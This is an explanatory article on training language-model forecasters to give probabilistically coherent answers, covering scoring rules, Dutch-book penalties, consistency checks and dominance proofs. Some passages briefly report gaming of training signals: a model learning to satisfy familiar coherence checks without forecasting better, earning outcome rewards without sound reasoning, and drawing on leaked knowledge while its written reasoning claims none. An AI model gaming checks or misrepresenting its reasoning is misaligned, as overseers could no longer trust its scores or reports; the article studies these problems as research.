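# Training forecasters on probabilistic coherence instead of accuracy

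## Forecasts that cannot be scored in time

A forecaster is a system that takes a question about the future and returns a probability. Weather services, prediction markets and panels of experts are all forecasters, and in recent years so are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The usual way to make a language model forecast better is to compare its probabilities with what happened and adjust the model accordingly. But the outcome of a question about 2060 won't be known for decades. Training on probabilistic coherence is a proposed alternative that rewards the forecaster when its answers to related questions fit together under the laws of probability, which anyone can check on the day of the forecast.

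*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecaster as a function from a set of questions to the numbers between 0 and 1. Most of the questions have yes-or-no answers. A question's resolution is the moment its answer becomes known.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 for a rate cut scores 0.09 if the cut happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 0.5 to everything scores exactly 0.25, so a forecaster that scores above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 0.5.

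The logarithmic score is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and here higher is better. The same forecast of 0.7 scores −0.36 if the cut happens. The two scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its worst possible value of 1, while the logarithmic score is −4.6 and falls without limit as the forecast approaches zero.

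Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose that probability is 0.7. The expected Brier score from reporting p is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which simplifies to 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.25, which is worse. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. Under the absolute error |p − y|, the expected error is 0.7 − 0.4p, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by reporting 1. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that counting the share of correct calls, with any forecast of 0.5 or more treated as a yes, is no better.

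Calibration is a property of many forecasts, not of one. In an example from the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), about 30% of the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 0.7 fail to happen. Calibration alone is a poor target, as *Pitfalls* shows with a conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% each to five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others is much more useful, but it is badly calibrated because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true. The more useful forecast also has the better Brier score, 0.85 compared with 0.99 when summed over the hundred questions.

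### Training on resolved questions

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, a program gives each a numerical reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A reward computed by applying a scoring rule to a resolved question is called an outcome reward.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generate a yes-or-no question from a collection of news articles frozen at some date, and show the model only material published by then. The model reasons to a probability four separate times. A second model, which has access to later news and is not part of the training, determines what happened. Each of the four attempts is given a logarithmic score, and training favours those that beat the average of the four.

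Suppose the four forecasts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. The rewards are the negative Brier scores, which are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with a mean of −0.30. Subtracting the mean gives the two lower forecasts −0.34 and −0.06, and the two higher ones +0.14 and +0.26. Training on one question therefore pushes the model toward whatever happened. Over thousands of questions, the upward and downward pushes balance where the forecast equals the true probability given the evidence, because the Brier score is proper.

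This works only if the rest of the algorithm does not change the score. A common variant also divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that this division can shift the probability the model learns to report, and they omit it.

Training models on outcomes does improve their forecasts, but the questions used have short horizons. *Future-as-Label* uses horizons from days to several weeks, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses 7 to 90 days. The forecast dates in *AlphaBet* all fall within seven months, starting just after the release of the model being trained. The horizons are short because a model may simply recall the answer to a question that resolved before the end of its training text (its knowledge cutoff). The longest question that is safe to train on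 is therefore about as long as the time between the cutoff and today, which is months for a current model.

### Waiting, and replaying the past

One option is to wait for the outcomes, but this is slow even for research. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observed that well-designed experiments on forecasts of ten years or more would take ten years or more to report. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the best-known forecasting tournament, looked one to six months ahead. A rare exception is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 5-, 10- and 25-year judgments that forecasters had made in 1988 and 1997. Waiting is even less practical for training, which needs thousands of outcomes (*Future-as-Label* used 5,120 examples), and the model that made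 the forecasts would be obsolete by the time the rewards arrived.

One stopgap is to score forecasts against the crowd's. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark with some horizons as long as ten years, grades forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the crowd's current forecast. The justification is that crowd forecasts tend to move toward the truth as resolution approaches, but this offers little support for the score when resolution is ten years away. A model trained on this score also gains nothing by being more accurate than the crowd.

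The other option is backtesting, in which researchers ask a ten-year question as if it were 2016 and grade the answer today. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, an article from FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, objects that any model in use today learned from text written during that decade. The model's answers would therefore come from memory and reveal little about its ability to forecast.

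*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can disregard what they know about later events when told to. Nine models answered 477 questions under an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Li and colleagues compared scores on questions whose answers the models had probably seen with scores on questions whose answers they could not have seen. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap, although around 98% of the written reasoning made no reference to later events. Because the two sets of questions might differ in difficulty, Li and colleagues also gave two models the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text extended past the events, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose training text ended before them, scored 0.204. On questions new to both models, GPT-5.1 was if anything slightly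 ahead.

A little leakage is enough to spoil a score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as a shift from the leak-free forecast toward the outcome. If the leak-free forecast was 0.4 and the event happened, the Brier score should be 0.36. A shift of half the distance moves the forecast to 0.7 and the score to 0.09. That improvement is three quarters of what knowing the outcome would give.

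Some evidence suggests that leakage is limited. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the Claude models score within 0.03 of each other before and after their cutoffs, with no sharp change at the boundary. Zhang and Stadie also find no significant leakage at the boundaries they tested in five models that had looked suspicious. But they prove that a flat before-and-after comparison cannot rule out leakage in a backtest, since a model legitimately has better background knowledge about some periods than others. Replay may well be tolerable for questions that span a few weeks. A ten-year question is harder because the model has a decade of later text to draw on. By Zhang and Stadie's analysis, leakage is also worst for outcomes that surprised people and then received heavy coverage, which are the outcomes one would most want a long-range forecaster to anticipate.

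Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls* gives the example of testing a forecaster in 2025 on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had resolved by 2025, the answer must be no.

*TEMPO* (2026) proposes training a model to leave later evidence out of its reasoning. A more thorough remedy is to use a model that never saw the later text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models, including ChronoGPT, which has one version for every year from 1999 to 2024. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931. It does worse on standard tests than a twin trained on the modern web, even without the anachronistic questions, and imperfect filtering has left it with some knowledge of the Second World War.

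Models like these make a decade-long replay possible in principle, but they are weaker forecasters. Training on the replay is harder still, because each update on a resolved event teaches the model a fact about the period that is relevant to the next question. *Pitfalls* considers sorting the events by date and concludes that this only teaches prediction over short horizons, because the model has always just learned what happened immediately before. Outcomes from the same decade are also correlated, because large shocks affect many of them at once. The COVID-19 pandemic affected nearly everything, so ten thousand questions about the 2010s and early 2020s provide far fewer than ten thousand independent training examples.

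### Questions that never resolve

Some forecasts can never be scored, however long one waits. The forecasting platform Metaculus lets users forecast the same event under two opposite conditions. In the example in Metaculus' *Introducing conditional pairs*, the community gives a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value declines if the search engine Bing reaches a 5% market share, and 44% if it does not. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores only the 44% forecast. Policy advice often includes conditional forecasts like these. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that policy-makers are unlikely to get evidence about the decision they did not take.

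Other questions have answers that nobody can determine exactly. Muehlhauser cites a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. A later study needed some guesswork to check even this seemingly checkable forecast, partly because the study's sources did not give figures for exactly 2000.

### Coherence and its neighbours

Suppose a friend gives a 60% chance of rain on Saturday, 50% on Sunday, 40% on both days and 90% on at least one. We can tell before the weekend that these forecasts are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce all four. Adding the chances for Saturday and Sunday double-counts the case where it rains on both days, so the chance of rain on at least one day must be 60 + 50 − 40 = 70%. Replacing 90% with 70% would make the forecasts coherent. Forecasts of 6%, 5%, 4% and 7% would also be coherent, though they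 make rain much less likely.

The same kind of check works however far in the future the forecast events are. A forecaster's probability of a crewed Mars landing by 2040 must not exceed its probability of one by 2060, and a violation is detectable today.

People who write about forecasting often call coherence "consistency", but they also use that word for other things, such as self-agreement, which means giving the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues mention an election model that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next, a difference that is little reason to discard the model. Self-agreement is weaker than coherence across different questions. A forecaster could give each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, every time and in every wording. It would agree with itself perfectly but still be incoherent.

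Coherence also applies over time. A forecaster who says 60% on Monday but expects to say 75% by Thursday should say 75% on Monday. New evidence will move a good forecast, but the forecaster should not expect it to rise or fall on average. A related rule applies to forecasts made on the same day. If a weather front has a two-thirds chance of arriving, and the chance of rain is 80% if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't, the forecast for rain has to be 60%.

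Finally, "consistent" can mean that the forecasts are plausible together. FutureSearch's example is an agent that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. These forecasts break no law of probability, but they imply that if Russia invades any other European country, there is a seven in eight chance that it invades Austria. Recognizing that this is absurd takes some knowledge of Europe. A reward for plausibility therefore depends on a judge's beliefs about the world, whereas a reward for coherence needs only the logical relations between the questions.

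The proposal concerns coherence in the strict sense and has a strong and a weaker version. The strong version is that coherence can replace the outcome reward. A pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, would be trained for coherence on unresolved questions without seeing any outcomes, and its probabilities would end up closer to what eventually happens. The weaker version is that coherence can supplement the outcome reward. Outcomes would train the forecaster on questions that resolve within months, and coherence would carry some of that accuracy over to logically related questions about 2060.

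## How coherence is turned into a reward

Training on coherence requires a coherence penalty, which is zero when a set of forecasts is coherent and grows as the forecasts become less coherent. The coherence reward is the negative of this penalty, and it can replace or supplement the outcome reward.

### From a question to a penalty

Paleka and colleagues built their pipeline to evaluate forecasters, but training requires the same steps. The first step is to collect base questions. They took some from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold and used a language model to turn news articles into others. GPT-4o also wrote 1,000 questions resolving by 2028 from a list of topics such as Brazil and the NBA.

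Each base question then goes into a set of logically related questions. A model writes the negation of a question P, or joins two questions P and Q into "P and Q" and "P or Q". Joining questions at random produces odd questions, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. A language model therefore rated 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance, and Paleka and colleagues kept the best 200 for each type of set. Another model call rejected sets whose questions lacked the intended logical relation.

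The forecaster answers each question in a separate session, and a short program computes the penalty from the numerical answers alone. Training then uses the penalty to update the model, a step that evaluation omits.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, build larger sets of related events around each question. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the question's complement, at least two rival outcomes that together with the original cover every possibility exactly once, and a chain of increasingly general events. For example, a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote is a more general event than the candidate winning by at least 5%, so its probability cannot be lower.

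### Dutch books and the largest sure loss

One way to measure incoherence is to treat each forecast as a price. A forecaster that gives an event 60% must agree to either buy or sell, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a combination of these bets that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite list of forecasts is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it.

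If all the prices come from a single probability distribution, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can make money in every case. The converse also holds, which makes the theorem useful for training. Any incoherence, even one that nobody thought to check for, exposes the forecaster to a sure loss.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes the size of that loss as a penalty. The events in a question set divide the possible futures into atoms, the finest cases that the events distinguish. For two unrelated questions P and Q there are four atoms: both happen, only P, only Q, or neither. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 otherwise, let pᵢ be the forecast for event i, and let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on it, with a negative stake for a bet against. The bettor's profit in atom j is Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), and the penalty is

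L(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bettor chooses stakes to maximize the worst-case profit. Total stakes must be limited because doubling every bet would otherwise double the profit. Finding the best stakes is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves exactly.

Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to both P and not-P. The bettor stakes half a unit against each. If P happens, the bet against P loses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the bet against not-P wins 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If P does not happen, the bet against P wins 0.30 and the bet against not-P loses 0.20. The bettor wins 0.10 either way, and no other choice of stakes guarantees more, so the penalty is 0.10.

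Andrews and Sarkar (2026) show in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that this penalty, the sure loss, equals the distance from the actual forecasts to the nearest coherent list, meaning a list of forecasts with zero penalty. The distance between two lists is the largest difference on any single question. In the example, the nearest coherent list is 50% and 50%, and each forecast moves by 0.10 to reach it.

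The paper's example uses a stock's next-day return, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. A model gave a 40% probability to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall 3.34 points short. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, and the bettor keeps a third of the gap, about 0.011.

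Andrews and Sarkar put 14 questions of this kind to 15 models for each of 100 stock-date pairs. The average sure loss ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. They also asked about the return on a single trading day two, five and ten years ahead, and the average losses were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. They could calculate these losses years before the returns needed for a Brier score would be known.

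The linear program takes much more computation as a question set grows. Twenty logically unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a million atoms. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large set, but that checking all subsets up to a fixed small size remains manageable. Checking only small subsets can miss an incoherence, however. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three candidates for a single post a 50% chance. Any two of these forecasts are coherent together, but all three add up to 150%, so staking a third of a unit against each candidate guarantees a profit of at least one sixth of a unit.

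### Ten checks for small sets

Paleka and colleagues use sets of two to four questions. Each type of set has a coherence check, a rule the forecasts must satisfy. In the table, F(P) is the forecast for P.

| Check | Questions in the set | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P; not-P | F(P) + F(not-P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P; Q, which is P reworded | F(P) = F(Q) |
| Consequence | P; Q, which follows from P | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
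| AndOr | P; Q; P and Q; P or Q | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
| And | P; Q; P and Q | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) |
| Or | P; Q; P or Q | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) |
| But | P; Q but not P; P or Q | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) |
| Cond | P; Q given P; P and Q | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| CondCond | P; Q given P; R given P and Q; all three | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
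| ExpEvidence | P; Q; P given Q; P given not-Q | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not-Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

The weekend rain forecasts that double-counted the chance of rain on both days fail AndOr, and the forecast that depends on a weather front is an example of ExpEvidence. Paraphrase tests only whether a forecaster gives the same answer when a question is reworded. Cond and CondCond generally track accuracy more closely than the other checks.

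A set of forecasts can satisfy one of these rules and still be incoherent. For example, forecasts of 0.3 for P, 0.3 for Q, 0.5 for "P and Q" and 0.1 for "P or Q" satisfy the AndOr rule, since both sides equal 0.6, but they make it more likely that both events happen than that at least one does. The linear program gives these forecasts a penalty of 0.20, because the bettor can buy half a ticket on "P or Q" at 0.1 and sell half a ticket on "P and Q" at 0.5. A reward built from separate rules therefore needs to apply several of them to the same questions.

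### Forecasts near 0 and 1

A simple penalty for negation is the distance between F(P) + F(not-P) and 1. It penalizes forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 as much as forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, because both pairs miss by 0.10. Paleka and colleagues find that counter-intuitive. In the second pair, the chance of not-P is 11% according to one forecast and 1% according to the other, an elevenfold difference. In the first pair, the chance of P is either 50% or 40%, a much smaller relative difference. The sure loss per unit staked has the same weakness, since it is 0.05 for both pairs.

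Their arbitrage metric limits the bettor by letting prices move as the bettor trades, rather than by capping the stakes. A bettor who moves the price of an event from F to p gains log p − log F if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − F) if it does not, using natural logarithms. The metric is the largest total gain that the bettor can guarantee across the question set by choosing the new prices. A bet on a conditional question is void if the condition fails.

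For negation, the bettor moves the two prices to p and 1 − p and picks the p that gives the same gain whether or not P happens. Writing a for F(P) and b for F(not-P), the gain is

V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

If the forecasts for P and not-P are both 0.6, the bettor moves both prices to 0.5. When P happens, the bettor loses log(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.18 on P and gains log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22 on not-P, for a net gain of about 0.04. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a gain of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give a gain of 0.057, more than five times the threshold.

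Most of the other checks have no convenient formula, so a program moves all the prices in small steps, keeping the bettor's gain equal in every possible outcome, until the prices are coherent.

The new prices are a coherent set of forecasts, but the arbitrage metric adjusts confident answers differently than an ordinary distance would. For the pair 0.89 and 0.01, minimizing squared distance gives 0.94 and 0.06, which raises the 0.01 forecast sixfold. The arbitrage metric gives about 0.966 and 0.034.

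Even so, the metric gives little weight to disagreements between very small probabilities. If a forecaster answers 0.2% to one wording of a question and 0.1% to another, the penalty is about 0.00017, less than 2% of the threshold. A twofold disagreement about the probability of a rare disaster matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing it, but it would hardly affect training.

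The second measure that Paleka and colleagues propose, the frequentist metric, compares a violation with ordinary noise. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the future n times and reports how often the event happened. Even with a perfect simulator its answers would scatter around the true probability p, with variance p(1 − p)/n. The metric divides the violation by the scatter one would expect from such a forecaster, leaving out n. For negation it is

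v = |a + b − 1| / √( a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001 ),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero when the forecaster is certain. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold at 0.129, which corresponds to 400 simulations and a 99% confidence level. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 just pass, with a score of 0.128. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.143, and the pair 0.89 and 0.01 scores 0.30, because a simulator's answers scatter less near 0 and 1.

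The thresholds are for counting failures. A training reward can use either metric directly because both rise smoothly from zero, so a forecaster whose answers differ by a percentage point between runs loses almost no reward.

### Adding the penalty to training

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, generalize this kind of reward. An ordinary training objective scores each answer separately. They add a function φ that scores the model's answers to a group of related questions, with higher values for more consistent answers. In their simplest version, φ is 0 if the answers have the required relation and −1 if they do not. The consistency objective is the expected value of φ over the answers the model might give. For a forecaster, φ can be the negative of the sure loss or of the arbitrage metric.

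They describe three ways of combining φ with ℒ:

- **A hard constraint** allows only models whose answers are fully consistent, and chooses the one among them that does best on ℒ. Gradient-based training generally cannot enforce this, so in practice a system generates several answers and discards the inconsistent ones.
- **A weighted penalty** maximizes ℒ + λ × (expected φ), where the number λ sets how much accuracy on single answers one would give up for consistency between them. Reinforcement learning can optimize this directly.
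- **Projection** looks for the consistent distribution of answers that is closest to the model's present one, then moves the model toward it. The usual shortcut is to generate answers, keep the consistent groups, and train the model to imitate them.

Yuan and colleagues use a weighted penalty to train a small model that revises the forecasts of a larger one. Their loss has three terms with roughly equal weights: the Brier score, a coherence penalty, and the squared distance from the larger model's original forecasts. The Brier score covers only the original questions, because the outcomes of most generated questions are unknown. The other two terms cover both original and generated questions. For complements and for groups of outcomes whose probabilities should sum to 1, the penalty is the squared violation. For chains of increasingly general events, the penalty applies only when the model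 gives an event a higher probability than a more general one.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests additional rewards for a different reason. Forecasting questions have so few possible outcomes that a model can often earn an outcome reward without sound reasoning. The paper proposes also scoring the consistency of the reasoning and the answers to related questions.

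All three of Pres and colleagues' methods keep ℒ, which they say prevents trivial solutions. Andrews likewise recommends using the sure loss for measurement and as an addition to other training signals, but not as an objective on its own, since coherent forecasts can be uninformative. This is a problem for the strong version of the proposal, which doesn't allow training on outcomes. That version could still use one option Pres and colleagues mention, in which ℒ rewards the model for staying close to a reference model. If the reference is the pretrained model, all the information about the world has to come from that model.

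### Dividing the penalty among the answers

The penalty is calculated for a set of questions, but training has to adjust individual answers. If a forecaster gives 0.8 to P and 0.5 to not-P, the total is 0.3 too high, but the penalty doesn't show which answer is too high.

Coherence is easiest to train for when the forecast is a direct output of the model. Yuan and colleagues read the forecast from the relative probabilities their model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word, so they can calculate the derivative of the penalty with respect to each forecast. A squared penalty on a complementary pair pushes both forecasts in the same direction by the same amount. When a model reasons in text and then writes down a number, this derivative isn't available, so training it requires reinforcement learning.

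The simplest method is to give every answer in the set the reward of the whole set. Pres and colleagues compare this to a cooperative game in which each question is a separate player and all players share one score. A good answer can be penalized because it was in the same set as a bad one, and this noise grows with the size of the set.

Averaging over several attempts reduces the noise. Suppose the model answers each question twice, giving 0.6 and 0.8 for P, and 0.4 and 0.5 for not-P. Each answer is paired with both answers to the other question, and the sure loss for each pair is half the distance of its sum from 1. The average loss is 0.025 for the answer 0.6 and 0.125 for 0.8. For not-P, it is 0.05 for 0.4 and 0.10 for 0.5. Training on these averages favours 0.6 and 0.4, which are coherent. It would favour them just as strongly if 0.8 were the better forecast for P, because the averages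 measure only how well each answer fits with the answers to the other question.

Another method from Pres and colleagues holds one answer fixed and moves the other toward agreement with it, then swaps their roles. For the weaker version of the proposal, the obvious answer to hold fixed is one already trained on outcomes.

Projection gives each answer its own target. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) applies the squared-distance version to systems that send parts of a problem to different models. In one example, four models each estimated the chance that a particular sector would produce the largest stock-market debut of an American AI startup in 2026. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the forecasts should have totaled 100%, but they totaled 250%. The nearest coherent forecasts are about 37 points lower for each sector. Equal reductions make the total correction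 as small as possible, but they are fair only if all four models were equally wrong.

### Asking questions separately or together

None of those four models was told that the others were forecasting the remaining sectors. Showing a model the whole question set makes coherence much easier. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock in a single prompt, the sure loss fell to about the size of rounding error. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced the loss, but pairing events with a looser logical connection increased it.

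Kotawala found a smaller effect on 20 sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. Models given only their own outcome had an average straight-line distance of 0.519 from coherence. When they were also given the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must sum to 1, and the other models' forecasts, the distance fell to 0.298. It fell in 16 of the 20 sets but did not reach zero in any.

A model that sees P and not-P side by side can make their probabilities sum to 1 by subtraction, without changing how it would answer either question alone. Users usually ask one question at a time, so a reward meant to improve those answers has to come from separate sessions, where the answers have only the model in common. Andrews and Sarkar still see a use for coherent answers to questions asked together. These suggest that the model can forecast coherently when something prompts it to think about related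 events, and training could encourage that reasoning even when the user asks a single question.

Separate sessions also allow the wording to vary. Adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to each prompt significantly increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. Among the remarks that increased it most was one in which the requester mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Andrews recommends writing several descriptions of each formal problem and penalizing the model when its forecasts for them disagree. But he would keep the model's role fixed within each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether forecasts made in different roles should agree.

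### Faulty sets and adversarial questions

The penalty assumes that the questions have a particular logical relation, but small differences in wording can break it. One of Paleka and colleagues' example questions, adapted from Metaculus, asks in its title whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but its detailed criteria accept a landing up to the end of 2030. Suppose the forecaster answers the title, while the generated negation follows the criteria. A landing in June 2030 would make both answers "no", so the two correct probabilities sum to less than 1, and the penalty would punish a forecaster who gave them.

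Kotawala shows that projection, which moves forecasts into the assumed coherent set, can worsen their expected Brier score if the true probabilities lie outside that set. On sets that contained an "or" question, projection made the score slightly worse, by 0.0027, a borderline result that Kotawala attributes to a small fraction of resolutions that did not match the assumed relation. Projection improved scores for the other three relations tested. Paleka and colleagues' verification step reduces such errors, but the verifier is also a language model and can fail to detect the same ambiguity as the model that wrote the question.

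The trainer must still choose which sets of questions to train on. Checking every relation for every question takes a lot of computation, so Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing a few random checks per question. They also worry that a model could learn to satisfy familiar checks without forecasting any better, and suggest using an adversary to find question sets on which the forecaster will do badly. Andrews proposes a second model that writes new problems based on earlier penalties.

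Dragonevskiy has built a coherence reward in which a small network learns to bet against the model's probabilities, and the model's penalty is the network's guaranteed profit. In an earlier experiment with a fixed adversary and no calibration term, half of the training runs produced a model that gave uninformative answers.

Faulty question sets are a more serious problem when an adversary writes the questions. A pair of questions that only look like negations of each other yields a penalty even against a perfect forecaster, so an adversary searching for large penalties will tend to find such pairs. Dragonevskiy's network cannot exploit this, because it bets only on statements whose logical relations are known by construction. Questions about the 2060s lack that guarantee, because a language model has to write them in ordinary prose.

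## What mathematics guarantees about removing incoherence

A forecaster that gives 0.6 to both P and not-P can improve its score without learning anything about P. If P happens, the forecaster's squared errors are 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, for a total of 0.52. If P doesn't happen, the two errors swap and the total is the same. Changing both forecasts to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.50 in either case. This improvement of 0.02 is certain on the day of the forecast, even if P is about an event in 2060.

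Every incoherent list of forecasts has this defect: some coherent list has a better total score in every possible outcome. Philosophers say that the coherent list dominates the incoherent one. This dominance is the main mathematical reason to expect a coherence reward to improve accuracy. But the size of the improvement matters as much as its certainty, and in this example the improvement is small.

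### From losing money to being inaccurate

De Finetti's betting theorem shows that a bettor can guarantee a profit against any incoherent forecaster. This does not obviously bear on accuracy. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) quotes Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara's objection that a sure loss of money has no bearing on whether the beliefs are true.

De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage also had an argument more closely related to accuracy. A player who cares only about money receives a dollar, reports a number for each of several propositions, and later repays a fraction of the dollar equal to the average squared error of those numbers. In Joyce's example, the player reports 0.6 for X and 0.2 for not-X, and repays 10 cents if X is true and 50 cents if it is false. Reporting 0.7 and 0.3 would have cost 9 or 49 cents, a penny less in either case.

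This argument assumes that squared error is the right way to measure inaccuracy. Joyce wanted a result that did not depend on that choice, so he listed six conditions that any reasonable measure should meet. One is that moving a single forecast toward the truth, with the others unchanged, always improves accuracy. Another is that the midpoint between two different but equally accurate lists is more accurate than either. He proved that under any measure meeting all six conditions, each incoherent list has a coherent one that dominates it. Squared error meets them, but Joyce was not certain that any essentially different measure does.

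Other philosophers had used calibration in similar arguments. His conditions rule it out because forecasts can become less well calibrated even as every one of them moves closer to the truth.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, replaced Joyce's list with the requirement that the score be proper and vary continuously with the forecast. Dennis Lindley had covered a broad class of scores in 1982, but his theorem applied to transformed forecasts and was harder to interpret. The theorem of Predd and colleagues has two parts:

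- For every incoherent list, some coherent list scores strictly better in every possible outcome.
- For a coherent list, no other list scores at least as well in every possible outcome.

The theorem covers both the logarithmic score and the Brier score, and it allows a different proper score for each question. It requires a finite list of questions, and Predd and colleagues did not settle whether it holds for discontinuous scores. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), which draws on later work by Pettigrew and Nielsen, drops the requirement that the total score be a sum of scores for individual questions.

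The guarantee can fail when the score is not proper, as with absolute error. Forecasts of 0.6 for P and 0.6 for not-P have a total absolute error of 1.0 whether or not P happens. Coherent forecasts of p and 1 − p have a total error of 2(1 − p) if P happens and 2p if it doesn't. These cannot both be below 1, so no coherent pair dominates 0.6 and 0.6.

### Proof for the Brier score

The proof treats a list of forecasts as a point in space, with one coordinate for each question. Forecasts of 0.6 for P and 0.6 for not-P are the point (0.6, 0.6). The outcome is also a point, (1, 0) if P happens and (0, 1) if it doesn't. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast point to the outcome point.

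De Finetti showed that the coherent lists are exactly the weighted averages of the outcome points, with the outcomes' probabilities as weights. These lists form the coherent set. For P and not-P, the set is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For larger question sets it can be a solid shape, but it is always convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Let f be an incoherent list, g the nearest point in the coherent set, and y any other point in that set. Now take a step from g toward y, covering a fraction t of the way. The squared distance to f becomes

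|f − g|² − 2t (f − g)·(y − g) + t²|y − g|²,

where the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If (f − g)·(y − g) were positive, a small enough step would reduce the distance to f. But the step ends inside the coherent set, and g is already the nearest point there. So (f − g)·(y − g) is zero or negative, which means that the angle at g is at least a right angle. It follows that

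|f − y|² = |f − g|² + |g − y|² − 2(f − g)·(y − g) ≥ |f − g|² + |g − y|².

Every outcome point is in the coherent set, so y can be the actual outcome, whatever it is. The total Brier score of f is therefore worse than that of g by at least |f − g|², the squared distance from f to g.

In the running example, each forecast moves by 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The angle at (0.5, 0.5) is a right angle, so the improvement is exactly 0.02. In general, if the probabilities of n mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes have a sum that differs from 1 by v, and none of the repaired forecasts would fall below zero, the squared distance is v²/n. The four stock-market forecasts in Kotawala's example added up to 2.5, so repairing them lowers their total Brier score by about 1.5²/4 = 0.56, whichever sector wins.

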